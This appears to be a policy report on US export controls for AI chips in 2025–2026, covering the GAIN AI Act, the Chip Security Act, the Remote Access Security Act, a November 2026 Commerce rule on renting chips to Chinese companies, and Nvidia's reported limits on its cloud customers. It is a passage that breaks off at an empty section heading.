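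Under the GAIN AI Act, a chipmaker seeking a license to sell advanced chips to a country of concern would have had to certify that American buyers had priority. LegisTrack's *GAIN AI Act of 2025*, a summary of the House bill, describes a 15-day public notice period during which any US person could exercise a right of first refusal. If Nvidia had planned to sell 50,000 chips to Tencent, for example, CoreWeave could have bought some of them instead.

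Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, led the push for the GAIN AI Act. In September 2025, Roger Wicker, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, included it in his manager's amendment, a package of changes to the defense bill that senators consider together. White House AI adviser David Sacks urged Senate Republicans to drop it, according to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). The administration worried that the act would undermine its strategy of selling American chips around the world and conflict with recent deals on sales to China.

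The Senate included the measure in the defense bill it passed in October, but the final bill in December left it out. Representative John Moolenaar had introduced a separate House version on October 31, and a Senate version followed on November 6. Neither appears to have left committee.

In July 2026 Banks got a stricter proposal, the AI Overwatch Act, into the Senate's next defense bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The act would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. GAIN AI would still have let Chinese companies apply for chips that no American buyer wanted, but AI Overwatch would keep Blackwell-class chips from them even when there was no American demand.

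### Why cloud companies could gain from GAIN AI

Microsoft publicly supported GAIN AI, and officials at Amazon's cloud unit privately told Senate staffers that they did too, according to BusinessWorld's *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia’s exports to China, WSJ reports*. The Wall Street Journal, which learned of Amazon's position from unnamed people, also reported that Anthropic supported the bill. Nvidia opposed it, which put the company publicly at odds with some of its biggest customers.

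Large cloud companies had an obvious reason to want priority while chips were scarce. The holder of a right of first refusal also pays nothing until using it. Even unused, the right could have helped American buyers, because a Chinese company may not want to spend months negotiating for chips that a competitor can claim at the last moment.

Nvidia's reasons for objecting are less obvious, because in a shortage it would have sold the chips anyway, to Microsoft instead of Tencent. But it would have lost some control over who bought its chips, and with fewer bidders it might have had to accept lower prices. It also wanted to keep Chinese developers on its software. The Decoder's *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions* reports that Nvidia warned of unnecessary interference in the market, and that some officials thought the Commerce Department already had the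 authority it needed.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted Congress to keep the measure. In its *Letter to Congress Keep the GAIN AI Act in the NDAA* (2025), the group rejected the idea that sales to China leave American buyers no worse off. The effect on American buyers depends on the chip. Few American companies would have wanted Nvidia's weaker H20, so a notice offering H20s might have drawn little interest. Making those H20s used memory and factory capacity that could have gone into better chips, but a right to buy finished H20s would not have directly shifted that capacity. The rule would have mattered much more for the H200, which American companies were already using.

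Priority in buying chips also does little for a company that has nowhere to power them. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* argued that the government should focus on clean energy for AI computing and attracting engineers.

Cloud companies may have cared as much about another part of the bill. According to investingLive's *Amazon, Microsoft back bill curbing Nvidia's China chip exports* (2025), they favored a clause that would let "trusted entities" export chips without government licenses. As a trusted entity, Microsoft might have been able to ship chips to its own data centers in the Emirates without the four-month wait it had in 2025. The exemption would depend on meeting security standards, according to LegisTrack's summary, so it was close to what Microsoft's Brad Smith had wanted in February 2025, which was strict conditions on data centers with no caps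 on chips.

Supporters presented the bill as a restriction on exports to China, but it would also have loosened controls on large American cloud companies. Microsoft's and Amazon's support for it is therefore weaker evidence that they wanted tighter export controls in general. This doesn't make priority for American buyers a bad idea, and the administration later used a version of it when it made H200 exports to China depend on deliveries to American buyers.

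### What the Chip Security Act would require

Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced the Chip Security Act in the House on May 15, 2025. FDD Action (2026), which endorsed the bill, lists a companion bill from Senator Tom Cotton. The original House bill would have made location verification a condition of exporting advanced chips. License holders would have had to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had reached the wrong user or showed signs of tampering, according to PolicyRisk. The Commerce Department would also have had a year to study further security mechanisms.

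In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–0 to approve a revised version of the Chip Security Act that gave the Commerce Department much more choice. The committee's definition of a "chip security mechanism" includes software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, among them periodic audits of the site where the chips are supposed to be (Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Commerce would have up to a year after the bill became law to require these mechanisms.

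The requirement would apply to covered chips exported to any country. A Polish data center can now buy advanced American chips without a license, but under the committee's text those chips would need some form of verification. This would bring back the kind of worldwide requirement that chipmakers fought in the AI Diffusion Rule, though without quotas or a general need for a license.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would need the equivalent of 10 more employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. The office also expected the government to deny more export licenses. It put the cost of the bill's mandates on private companies below $214 million a year, the threshold in federal budget law. That estimate covers only the cost of answering Commerce's requests for information, because new conditions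 on an export license do not count as mandates under the same law. It therefore gives little indication of what Nvidia would have to spend to build tracking into its chips or send auditors to Malaysia.

Cotton's version went into Wicker's package for the 2027 defense bill. In September 2026, the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, led a letter asking congressional leaders to remove Cotton's version, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

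### Whether location checks would create a security weakness

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that chips should not contain backdoors or "kill switches," which would let someone disable the chips remotely. He wrote that hackers could find and use these controls, and that customers would stop trusting American technology.

This is a good argument against kill switches, because if the US government could turn off every Nvidia chip in a Warsaw hospital, an attacker who stole the right key could too. But the committee's version of the Chip Security Act requires only a reliable way to find out whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. An annual audit, in which a person counts servers and checks serial numbers, would give hackers nothing to attack.

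Electronic checks, such as timing a chip's reply to a trusted server, carry some risk. The code that handles the server's message could contain a flaw, and stolen records could reveal where a company keeps its chips. Neither gives an attacker a switch for turning off the chips. Data centers already run remote management software that has much more power over their machines than these checks would.

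Nvidia had more reason to worry about the original bill, because the study of further mechanisms could have led Commerce to ask for stronger controls later. A company that builds a channel for checking locations may also find it harder to refuse a government that wants to send other commands through that channel.

#### Nvidia's own location software

In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centers. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could show which country a chip was in, but would not elaborate on whether the software could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

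Offering this software was consistent with Reber's position, which distinguished optional software under the user's control from hidden controls in hardware. A bank that installs Fleet Intelligence can decide what the software reports and can remove it. Voluntary software helps an honest company find its own chips, but a smuggler can also remove it, so it can expose a dishonest company only if somebody expects regular reports and investigates when they stop.

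On November 30, 2026, three days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The software can track chips for US government audits. Nvidia could still object to building location checks into hardware or to letting the government choose the method, but it could hardly argue after this that reporting a chip's location was too dangerous in itself.

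#### Whether the checks are feasible

The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, told MIT Technology Review in November that when technical safeguards came up in private, Nvidia, a member of the association, had responded, "yeah, of course we can do this." He said Nvidia never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026).

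Both statements could be true. Making a chip report its location is a fairly small engineering task compared with designing the chip, but it is much harder to prevent a smuggler who has the machine and plenty of time from faking the report. The committee's text allows for this difficulty by calling for verification only "to the maximum extent practicable," with techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law.

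Rehman, who claims no legal experience, thinks the text is too weak. Commerce could choose periodic audits over electronic checks, and an operator that knew when the auditors were coming could move incriminating equipment beforehand, or keep the servers in place until the auditors had left. If 10,000 H100s went to China the day after an annual audit, they could perform 10^26 operations in less than 10 months at 40 percent of peak speed, before the next audit. Surprise inspections or frequent electronic checks would leave much less time.

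#### Customers' trust

In the September letter, the associations wrote that even "creating the impression" of deeper government control over American technology was harmful. This objection applies even if the checks are safe, because a foreign ministry may avoid chips that report to Washington however well engineers have designed the reporting.

Some evidence supports this concern. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip and pointed to calls in Congress for tracking. But Beijing also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, so its complaint is a poor guide to how Poland or India would react. Buyers in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia accepted reporting requirements in exchange for tens of thousands of chips.

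### Extending export controls to rented computing

The House passed an earlier Remote Access Security Act by voice vote in September 2024, but the bill stalled in the Senate (Quiver Quantitative's *H.R. 8152*). Representative Mike Lawler introduced the current version in April 2025. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51–0, and the House passed it 369–22 on January 12, 2026 (The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*). It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, which already had a companion bill from Senator Dave McCormick.

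The bill would let Commerce regulate remote access under the Export Control Reform Act, in addition to exports and transfers. It would not itself require a license for any rental or make cloud companies identify their customers. Commerce would first have to determine that a use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. It would also have to inform two congressional committees about planned rules, but would not need their approval.

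Supporters mostly talked about China. "You can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either," Huizenga told the House, according to the *Congressional Record*. Another sponsor, Michael Baumgartner, told members that the bill defined remote access as access by people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The *Remote Access Security Act*, as passed by the House, has no such list and applies to any "foreign person," so Commerce could also use the power against a customer in Brazil or Germany if it found a serious enough risk.

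The definition covers access on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis." It is unclear whether "negligent" refers to the foreign user or the cloud company, so a company that never asked who was renting 20,000 chips would risk a court applying the word to it. The bill could therefore encourage cloud companies to check their customers without requiring them to. In a criminal case, prosecutors would still have to prove as culpable a state of mind as they do now.

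It would also cover chips inside the United States, because the user only has to be in a different place from the chip. The Commerce Department could regulate a Shanghai company that rents chips in Virginia, though export law had largely not covered such rentals before.

Gabe Amo, a Democrat, linked the bill to the loss of the Diffusion Rule, which he called imperfect but which had addressed remote access. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued its own rule on remote access in November 2026 without waiting for the bill. Congress could still make the agency's authority explicit, which would make such rules harder to challenge in court.

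In June 2026, Moolenaar and Josh Gottheimer proposed a much milder measure, the Cloud Security Act. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report to Commerce suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). A clear right to report could ease the privacy-law problem that BSA had raised in 2024, but a provider that preferred not to know about its customers would still not have to report anything.

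### The defense bill in December 2026

Support for chip controls grew in November after reports about Huang's relationship with a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing denies the allegation. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of a "developing consensus" on limiting China's access to chips (The Korea Times, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026). On December 3, Senate Banking chairman Tim Scott supported the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

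Faisal reports that Scott's approval was the last one negotiators needed to add three bills: AI Overwatch, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking machines. The Remote Access Security Act was not one of the three, but AI Overwatch included McCormick-backed language on Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad. Negotiators had kept a choice between location tracking and inventory monitoring in the Chip Security Act. Congress had not yet released the final text, so any of these terms could still change.

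### Who supported and opposed the bills

The table covers the two bills on which companies' or associations' positions are best known. Their views on the Remote Access Security Act are unclear. A company whose view is unclear may still take a side by lobbying in private or letting an association speak for it.

| Company or association | GAIN AI Act | Chip Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Opposed publicly | Called the checks feasible in private, according to Foster |
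| AMD | Unclear | Unclear |
| Microsoft | Supported publicly | Unclear |
| Amazon | Supported privately, according to unnamed sources | Unclear |
| Google | No position as of November 2025 | Unclear |
| Oracle | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear |
| Anthropic | Supported, according to the Wall Street Journal | Reported as an exception to the industry campaign against the 2026 chip bills |
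| Semiconductor Industry Association | Unclear | Opposed publicly |
| Information Technology Industry Council | Unclear | Opposed publicly |

Business Recorder (2025) lists Google, Meta and Trump as undecided on GAIN AI. Mills (2026), in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, reported that Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the China provisions in the 2027 defense bill, including AI Overwatch. This is not direct evidence of AMD's view of location checks.

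Nvidia's public position had become less clear by December. At the Senate hearing, Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill the year before, then asked, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Huang said he did not recall the comment.

The associations' letter may not reflect the view of every member. OpenAI and Google belong to the council that led it, but membership doesn't show whether either company asked for the letter, disagreed with it or paid much attention to it. Buyers and sellers of chips had different interests in GAIN AI, and not all buyers took a side. Amazon reportedly lobbied for the bill while Google took no position, although both run large clouds and design their own chips.

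Microsoft's position on tracking chips also can't be inferred from its support for GAIN AI. It could benefit from priority over Chinese buyers and an exemption for its own exports, whereas location checks might add work at its foreign data centers. The Semiconductor Industry Association raised serious doubts about whether those checks were feasible, but Nvidia did not share them, according to Foster.

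## The November 2026 rule on renting chips to Chinese companies

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could often rent advanced American chips that they were not allowed to buy. If Alibaba had ordered Nvidia chips for its own data center in Malaysia, the seller would have needed an export license because Alibaba is headquartered in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had imposed this requirement before the AI Diffusion Rule, and it applied worldwide, as *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) explains. If a Malaysian company had bought the same chips and rented them to Alibaba, the seller would usually have needed no license.

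The New York Times reported a case of this kind in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) relays the newspaper's report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips there for Alibaba, in a data center belonging to the Malaysian group YTL.

According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the gap came from BIS's 2009 advice that supplying computing capacity was not an export, which the agency repeated in 2014. A BIS rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 closed much of the gap. Wiley concludes that the rule considerably narrows BIS's earlier position but does not overturn it.

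The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the 132-page rule without first asking for comments (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Oracle's Ken Glueck had objected when the Biden administration did the same with the Diffusion Rule. More unusually, BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the new rule. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). BIS will still have to interpret the rule and decide on license applications.

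### Who needs a license

An exporter now needs a license to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data center that it knows will provide a large amount of computing to a Chinese company. The rule also covers computing provided to companies from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo. A company counts as Chinese if its headquarters or its ultimate parent's headquarters are in China. BIS will decide applications case by case, so it has not banned these rentals.

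Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's May 2025 guidance, a supplier needed a license only if it knew that a model would serve a weapons or military-intelligence purpose. The November 2026 rule instead bases the requirement on the supplier's knowledge of who the customer is and how much computing it will get. A supplier can therefore need a license to serve a Chinese start-up training an ordinary commercial chatbot in Johor, which the guidance did not require. The rule also covers computing for both training and running advanced models, whereas the guidance covered only training.

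As before, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability. If a new company in Warsaw orders 5,000 chips and its only announced customer is ByteDance, the exporter could hardly claim not to know who would use them. But only what the exporter knew at the time of the transaction counts, so an honest exporter whose buyer lied or later changed its plans is in a much better position.

A data center may need a license if its plans change after it buys the chips. If a Polish telephone company buys 2,000 H100s for local banks and decides a year later to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer, it needs a license first. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the company bought the chips secondhand and never dealt with the original exporter.

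The rule can also cover American chips built into foreign products, such as servers assembled in Taiwan. Export law often exempts foreign-made goods that contain only a small share of controlled American parts, but Morrison Foerster explains that companies cannot use this exemption if they know about a prohibited rental.

BIS says that data centers and exporters must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checking for any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. In May 2025 it had only recommended such checks. A data center operator with American chips must now learn enough about its larger customers to know whether it needs a license. This is the closest the administration has come to putting a know-your-customer (KYC) duty for cloud computing into a general rule.

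The license requirement also covers indirect access. For example, an operator in Johor might rent 1,000 H100s to a Singapore reseller, which then rents them to Alibaba. The operator therefore has to ask about the reseller's customers as well as its owners.

#### The exemption for recommender systems

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for an online shop or videos for a social network. It argued that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. A Chinese retailer training a model to recommend clothes can therefore still rent a large cluster without a license.

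The exemption is hard to apply because the chips that run recommender systems can also train language models. ByteDance needs enormous recommender systems for its video apps, but it also develops chatbots. An operator that relies on the exemption has to know what ByteDance is doing with the chips. In 2024 the software association BSA told Commerce that cloud providers lack the technical ability to find this out. The operator could get a written promise from ByteDance, but it would be hard to verify that ByteDance was keeping the promise when using the rented servers.

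#### American companies and chips in the United States

The rental requirement has no exemption for American cloud companies. If Microsoft wants to use a data center in Johor to provide a Chinese company with enough computing to trigger the requirement, it needs a license.

The rule does not appear to require a license for a Shanghai company to rent chips located in Virginia. It covers exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, and chips that stay in the United States go through none of these transactions. BIS also describes the rule's target as "overseas data centers." The Remote Access Security Act would let Commerce regulate rentals of chips in the United States too.

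Treating Virginia more leniently makes some sense, since American authorities can inspect a data center there and serve its owner with a court order. But a Chinese developer gets the same computing from an H100 in Virginia as from one in Johor. If the aim is to keep Chinese companies from training advanced models on American chips, this is a large omission.

### How many chips the limit allows

The requirement applies when a data center gives Chinese companies access to chips whose total processing performance (TPP) adds up to more than 12,000,000. That is equivalent to about 758 H100s, each with a TPP of about 15,800.

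The limit is lower for newer chips. Nvidia's published figures for its GB300 systems work out to 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second per chip. That gives a TPP of 15,000 × 4, or 60,000, and a limit of 200 chips. Nvidia sells these chips in racks of 72, so a data center could rent two racks to Chinese customers without a license, but not three.

| | H100 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second used for TPP | 989 trillion at 16 bits | 15,000 trillion at 4 bits |
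| TPP per chip | about 15,800 | 60,000 |
| Chips within the limit | about 758 | 200 |
| Approximate power needed | 1.1 megawatts | 0.4 megawatts |

The GB300's TPP is highest at 4 bits, but developers do much of their training at higher precision. At 16 bits, 200 GB300s are only about as fast as 500 H100s, so the limit is stricter for a customer training on the newer chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association had complained that the Diffusion Rule's low-volume limit would cover fewer chips as they improved, and this limit will too unless BIS raises it.

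A cluster at the limit is small by the standards of AI development. At 40 percent of peak speed, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the Diffusion Rule's threshold for controlling model weights. In three months they could perform about 2.3 × 10^24, enough to train a useful model but one far less advanced than the leading models.

BIS may have had good reason to set a low limit, because a customer can rent from several companies at once. If the limit had been 50,000 H100s, a Chinese developer could have rented a frontier-scale cluster from one operator without anyone applying for a license. But a low limit also means more applications. The rule covers rentals about a tenth the size of the 10-megawatt data centers that BIS had singled out for extra scrutiny in May 2025.

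TPP measures speed, so a customer that rents 800 H100s exceeds the limit whether it rents them for an afternoon or a year. A cautious operator would also add up the chips rented by all its Chinese customers. Ten customers with 100 H100s each would take a site over the limit, although none would alone.

#### Linked data centers

Morrison Foerster explains that, when applying the limit, BIS adds up the computing in "linked data centers," meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If an operator rents Alibaba 300 H100s at each of three linked sites, the total is about 14.2 million TPP and the operator needs a license. If the sites are not linked, each one provides about 4.7 million TPP, well below the limit.

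This could be awkward for the largest cloud companies, which usually connect their sites so that customers can move work between them. A company with eight linked sites could reach the limit by renting only 100 H100s to Chinese customers at each. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the computing for Chinese customers from the rest. That might keep each site below the limit, but customers would lose some of the flexibility they pay a large cloud company for.

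A Chinese company could also rent 750 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators. Training one large model across them would be difficult, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and connections between distant sites are slow. Running a finished model would be much easier, since each site can hold its own copy and answer different users. The limit is therefore better at preventing large training runs than at stopping Chinese companies from serving customers on American chips.

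### The February deadline for existing rentals

Data centers that were providing this much computing to Chinese companies before the rule came out have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that operators that continue without one will "face future export restrictions."

An operator has to obtain the license by then, not just apply for it. Even one that applied on the first day would need an answer within three months. Microsoft waited four months for its chips for the Emirates after the May 2025 agreement. BIS also has to review rentals in many countries at once, and it has published no limit on how long a decision may take.

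The threat of future restrictions is most serious for an operator that wants to expand. A company in Johor that has all the chips it needs could keep renting them to a Chinese customer and accept that it may not get more. But it would still need spare parts, repairs and eventually new chips, and BIS could cut off much of that supply by adding the company to the Entity List.

BIS used that list on November 24, five days after the rule took effect. Mustaffa (2026) reported in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* that BIS added Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation for possible smuggling, and six related companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, including Speedmatrix. Megaspeed denies smuggling. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the Malaysian companies would be involved in diverting advanced computing hardware, so it was acting on suspected diversion rather than a missed license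 deadline.

### Licenses for five more countries

The other main part of the rule restricts where exporters can send chips, regardless of who rents them. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to five countries that BIS says have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

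Exporters do not need a license to send chips to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, provided that they meet reporting duties, which Stan describes as monthly reports. Google can therefore keep bringing chips into Malaysia for its own data centers, while YTL has to wait for a license. This gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones, even those that are honest and have no Chinese customers.

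There is also a security argument for the advantage, since an American parent company is easier to punish. But American companies can also have Chinese customers, so one operating in Malaysia still has to check whether those customers put it over the rental limit.

In one respect, this is stricter on small buyers in the five countries than the Diffusion Rule. A Brazilian university could have imported up to 1,700 H100s a year under that rule's low-volume exception, but now it needs a license even for a few servers, unless another exception covers them. However, BIS has not capped how many chips a country may receive.

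BIS also formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, so a Polish or Indian data center with no large Chinese customers can still buy advanced American chips without a license. It no longer has to rely on BIS's promise not to enforce the old rule.

Governments, as well as companies, could face penalties. BIS said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond by restricting imports from them, adding license requirements or lowering their status in the export control system. For Malaysia, which exports electronics to the United States, import restrictions could be more damaging than losing some chips.

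#### Chip designers in third countries

The rule also tightens checks on the factories that make and package chips. A Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia's chips might set up a design company in Singapore and have a factory in Taiwan make the chips it designs. BIS had already told factories to presume that many advanced chips were meant for data centers unless the factories could show otherwise. Factories now have fewer ways to show that a chip is not for data centers if its designer, or the designer's parent company, is in a country to which AI chip exports require a license. Honest designers in Singapore will probably also find it harder to get their chips made.

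### How the rule differs from the 2024 cloud proposal

The November rule covers far fewer customers than Commerce's unfinished 2024 cloud proposal, but it does more than make companies identify them.

| Question | 2024 cloud proposal | November 2026 rule on rentals |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to check? | American cloud providers and their foreign resellers | Exporters, and operators of data centers abroad that use advanced American chips |
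| Whose identity matters? | Every foreign customer and its beneficial owners | Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country |
| At what scale? | Any account, even a free trial, with separate reports on large training runs | More than 12,000,000 TPP, or about 758 H100s |
| Who is told? | Commerce, through yearly certifications and reports on training runs | BIS, through a license application |
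| For what purpose? | To deter cyberattacks and track foreign training of models that could assist them | To keep Chinese companies from using American chips for advanced models |
| Can the rental go ahead? | Generally yes, once the provider has verified the customer | Only if BIS grants a license |

The 2024 proposal was aimed at customers such as a hacker who rents a single server in Virginia with a stolen credit card, but the new rule does not affect that rental. The proposal would also have required a Brazilian retailer to prove its identity, which the retailer now has to do only if an operator needs to rule out a Chinese parent behind a large order. The new rule does require a license if a Shanghai developer wants to rent 1,000 H100s in Johor from a Malaysian operator. The proposal would have covered that operator only if it was reselling an American provider's service.

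The cloud industry got one of its 2024 requests. The Computer & Communications Industry Association and ten other associations had asked Commerce to consider limiting reports on training runs to customers from countries of concern, and the new rule covers only those customers. The associations had also complained that providers often do not know how their customers train models. BIS mostly avoided that problem by counting chips instead, but providers still face it when applying the exemption for recommender systems.

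BIS set a much stricter size limit than BSA had wanted. BSA had suggested applying KYC requirements to training runs of 10^26 operations or more, but the new limit covers even clusters that would need more than a decade to complete such a run. The BIS rule also requires permission above its threshold, whereas BSA had proposed only customer checks.

### Malaysia's response

Malaysia has much to lose. In the first nine months of 2026, it approved data center and cloud investments worth 123.5 billion ringgit, about $30 billion. That was 35 percent of all the investment it approved, Mustaffa reported. Its 117 data centers have a combined maximum power demand of about 23,500 megawatts, an average of about 200 megawatts each. An average site using H100s could reach the rental limit with about half a percent of its power.

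On November 18, Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani told operators to comply with the rule and said it would give investors "clear direction," according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). But he planned to ask Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and the rules on providing services to third parties. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reported a similar call for guidance and support for companies. Johari said Malaysia had not received evidence of data center tenants illegally reexporting chips. His statement does not address the American concern about rentals, because a tenant can use chips for a Chinese company without moving them.

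After BIS added Megaspeed and its related companies to the Entity List, Malaysia's trade ministry had its investment agency tell data centers not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services. American officials cannot easily inspect data centers in Johor, so this kind of cooperation may matter as much as the threat to withhold chips.

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim set a limit on that cooperation in parliament on December 1. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reported that he said Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies, but would not agree to stop companies from China or elsewhere from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. He said the American condition was that chips made by US companies in Malaysia be exported only to the United States. BIS's summary of the November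 rule contains no such requirement and deals with chips going into Malaysia, so Anwar may have been describing separate trade negotiations.

### Early signs of lost business

The evidence of lost business so far comes from bankers, investors and people in the property industry. Banking executives said that about half of all financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centers had stalled, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026). That article appeared on November 13, three days before BIS released the rule, so the banks cannot have been reacting to the 12,000,000 TPP limit. They may have been reacting to the smuggling investigation or to rumors of new controls.

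EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026), citing The Edge Malaysia, reported that shares in MN Holdings fell as much as 19 percent during trading on November 17, after the announcement. The fall shows that some investors were worried, but not how many customers the company will lose.

Samuel Tan, who runs a property consultancy, told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective but had not left Johor. He expected lenders to be wary of projects that rely mainly on Chinese demand or cannot show how they will follow the American rules. A former manager of a Malaysian data center project was gloomier and said that up to half of the future capacity under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen." He explained that some operators had reserved large amounts of electricity in advance, half of it for Chinese clients. His estimate is one unnamed person's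 guess, and capacity meant for Chinese clients could still go to others while computing is scarce.

None of these figures measures canceled contracts, and operators have little reason to cancel before they know whether BIS will grant licenses. The first test of the rule will therefore come around the February deadline. If BIS approves most applications, the rule's main effect will be to show the US government who is renting American chips. If it refuses most of them, Chinese developers will have to find computing elsewhere, and their choices will be better evidence of whether refused customers turn to Chinese suppliers, as Nvidia argues.

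### Industry's response before the comment deadline

Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, called the rule "an important step in keeping chips out of ill-intentioned hands" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

The positions of cloud companies, chipmakers and their trade associations on the final rule are less clear. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle could lose Chinese customers abroad, but they gain an advantage over local competitors in five countries. Nvidia and AMD could lose sales to data centers that serve Chinese companies, though in a shortage they can sell those chips to other buyers. Neoclouds with many Chinese customers have the most obvious reason to object. China's official response is also unclear.

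Companies have until January 19, 2027 to file comments with BIS, so their lack of a clear position in early December does not mean they consent. Industry groups often wait until the deadline to file. In 2024, the Internet Infrastructure Coalition dated its comments on the cloud proposal April 29, the day they were due.

Morrison Foerster identifies the size of the limit and the method for adding up linked data centers as key issues for comment. It also points to BIS's disputed claims about the legality of earlier rentals, which could expose companies to penalties for business they thought was lawful. The rule is already in force, so operators have to comply with it while they comment. The comment period ends 29 days before existing rentals need a license, which leaves BIS little time to change the limit first.

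## Nvidia's own limits on its cloud customers

Nvidia was limiting how much computing power its cloud customers could rent to Chinese companies before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its November 2026 rule. Nvidia has not published its requirements, so they became known through news reports, most of which relied on unnamed people.

### The reported restrictions

On November 3, 2026, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told cloud customers to sell at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese companies. The newspaper cited five people familiar with the matter, according to *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). The limit applied to new contracts but not existing ones. Nvidia's salespeople and regional teams told customers about it orally. *Nvidia зобов'язала дата-центри продавати щонайменше 51% послуг не китайським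 клієнтам* (InternetUA, 2026) reports that they had done so worldwide over the previous few months.

Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the limit to the news agency AFP. In its statement, the company said that "America cannot win the AI race unless America's AI infrastructure wins worldwide" and that US policy encouraged clouds built on American technology to win customers in every region, which is hard to reconcile with a limit on customers from one country.

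On November 26 CNBC reported, citing two people, that sellers of Nvidia chips had told neoclouds they would supply no chips if Chinese companies would rent any of the capacity. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, notes that this was stricter than Nvidia's own limit. It is unclear whether Nvidia asked the sellers to go further. Nvidia did not immediately respond to CNBC.

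Nvidia also wants each neocloud to provide a list of its customers and the capacity each one needs before Nvidia allocates any chips. The Information reported this in *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia*, as summarized by Faisal (2026) in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*. Faisal does not say how many people the report relied on. Nvidia declined to comment.

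The Financial Times described Nvidia's own limit as a share of services sold, while Stan's later article and Faisal describe it as a share of chips rented. Suppose an operator in Johor rents 550 of its 1,000 chips to Chinese customers at a discount, and they bring in 45 percent of its revenue. The operator would meet a limit based on revenue but break one based on chips.

### What the check can and cannot find

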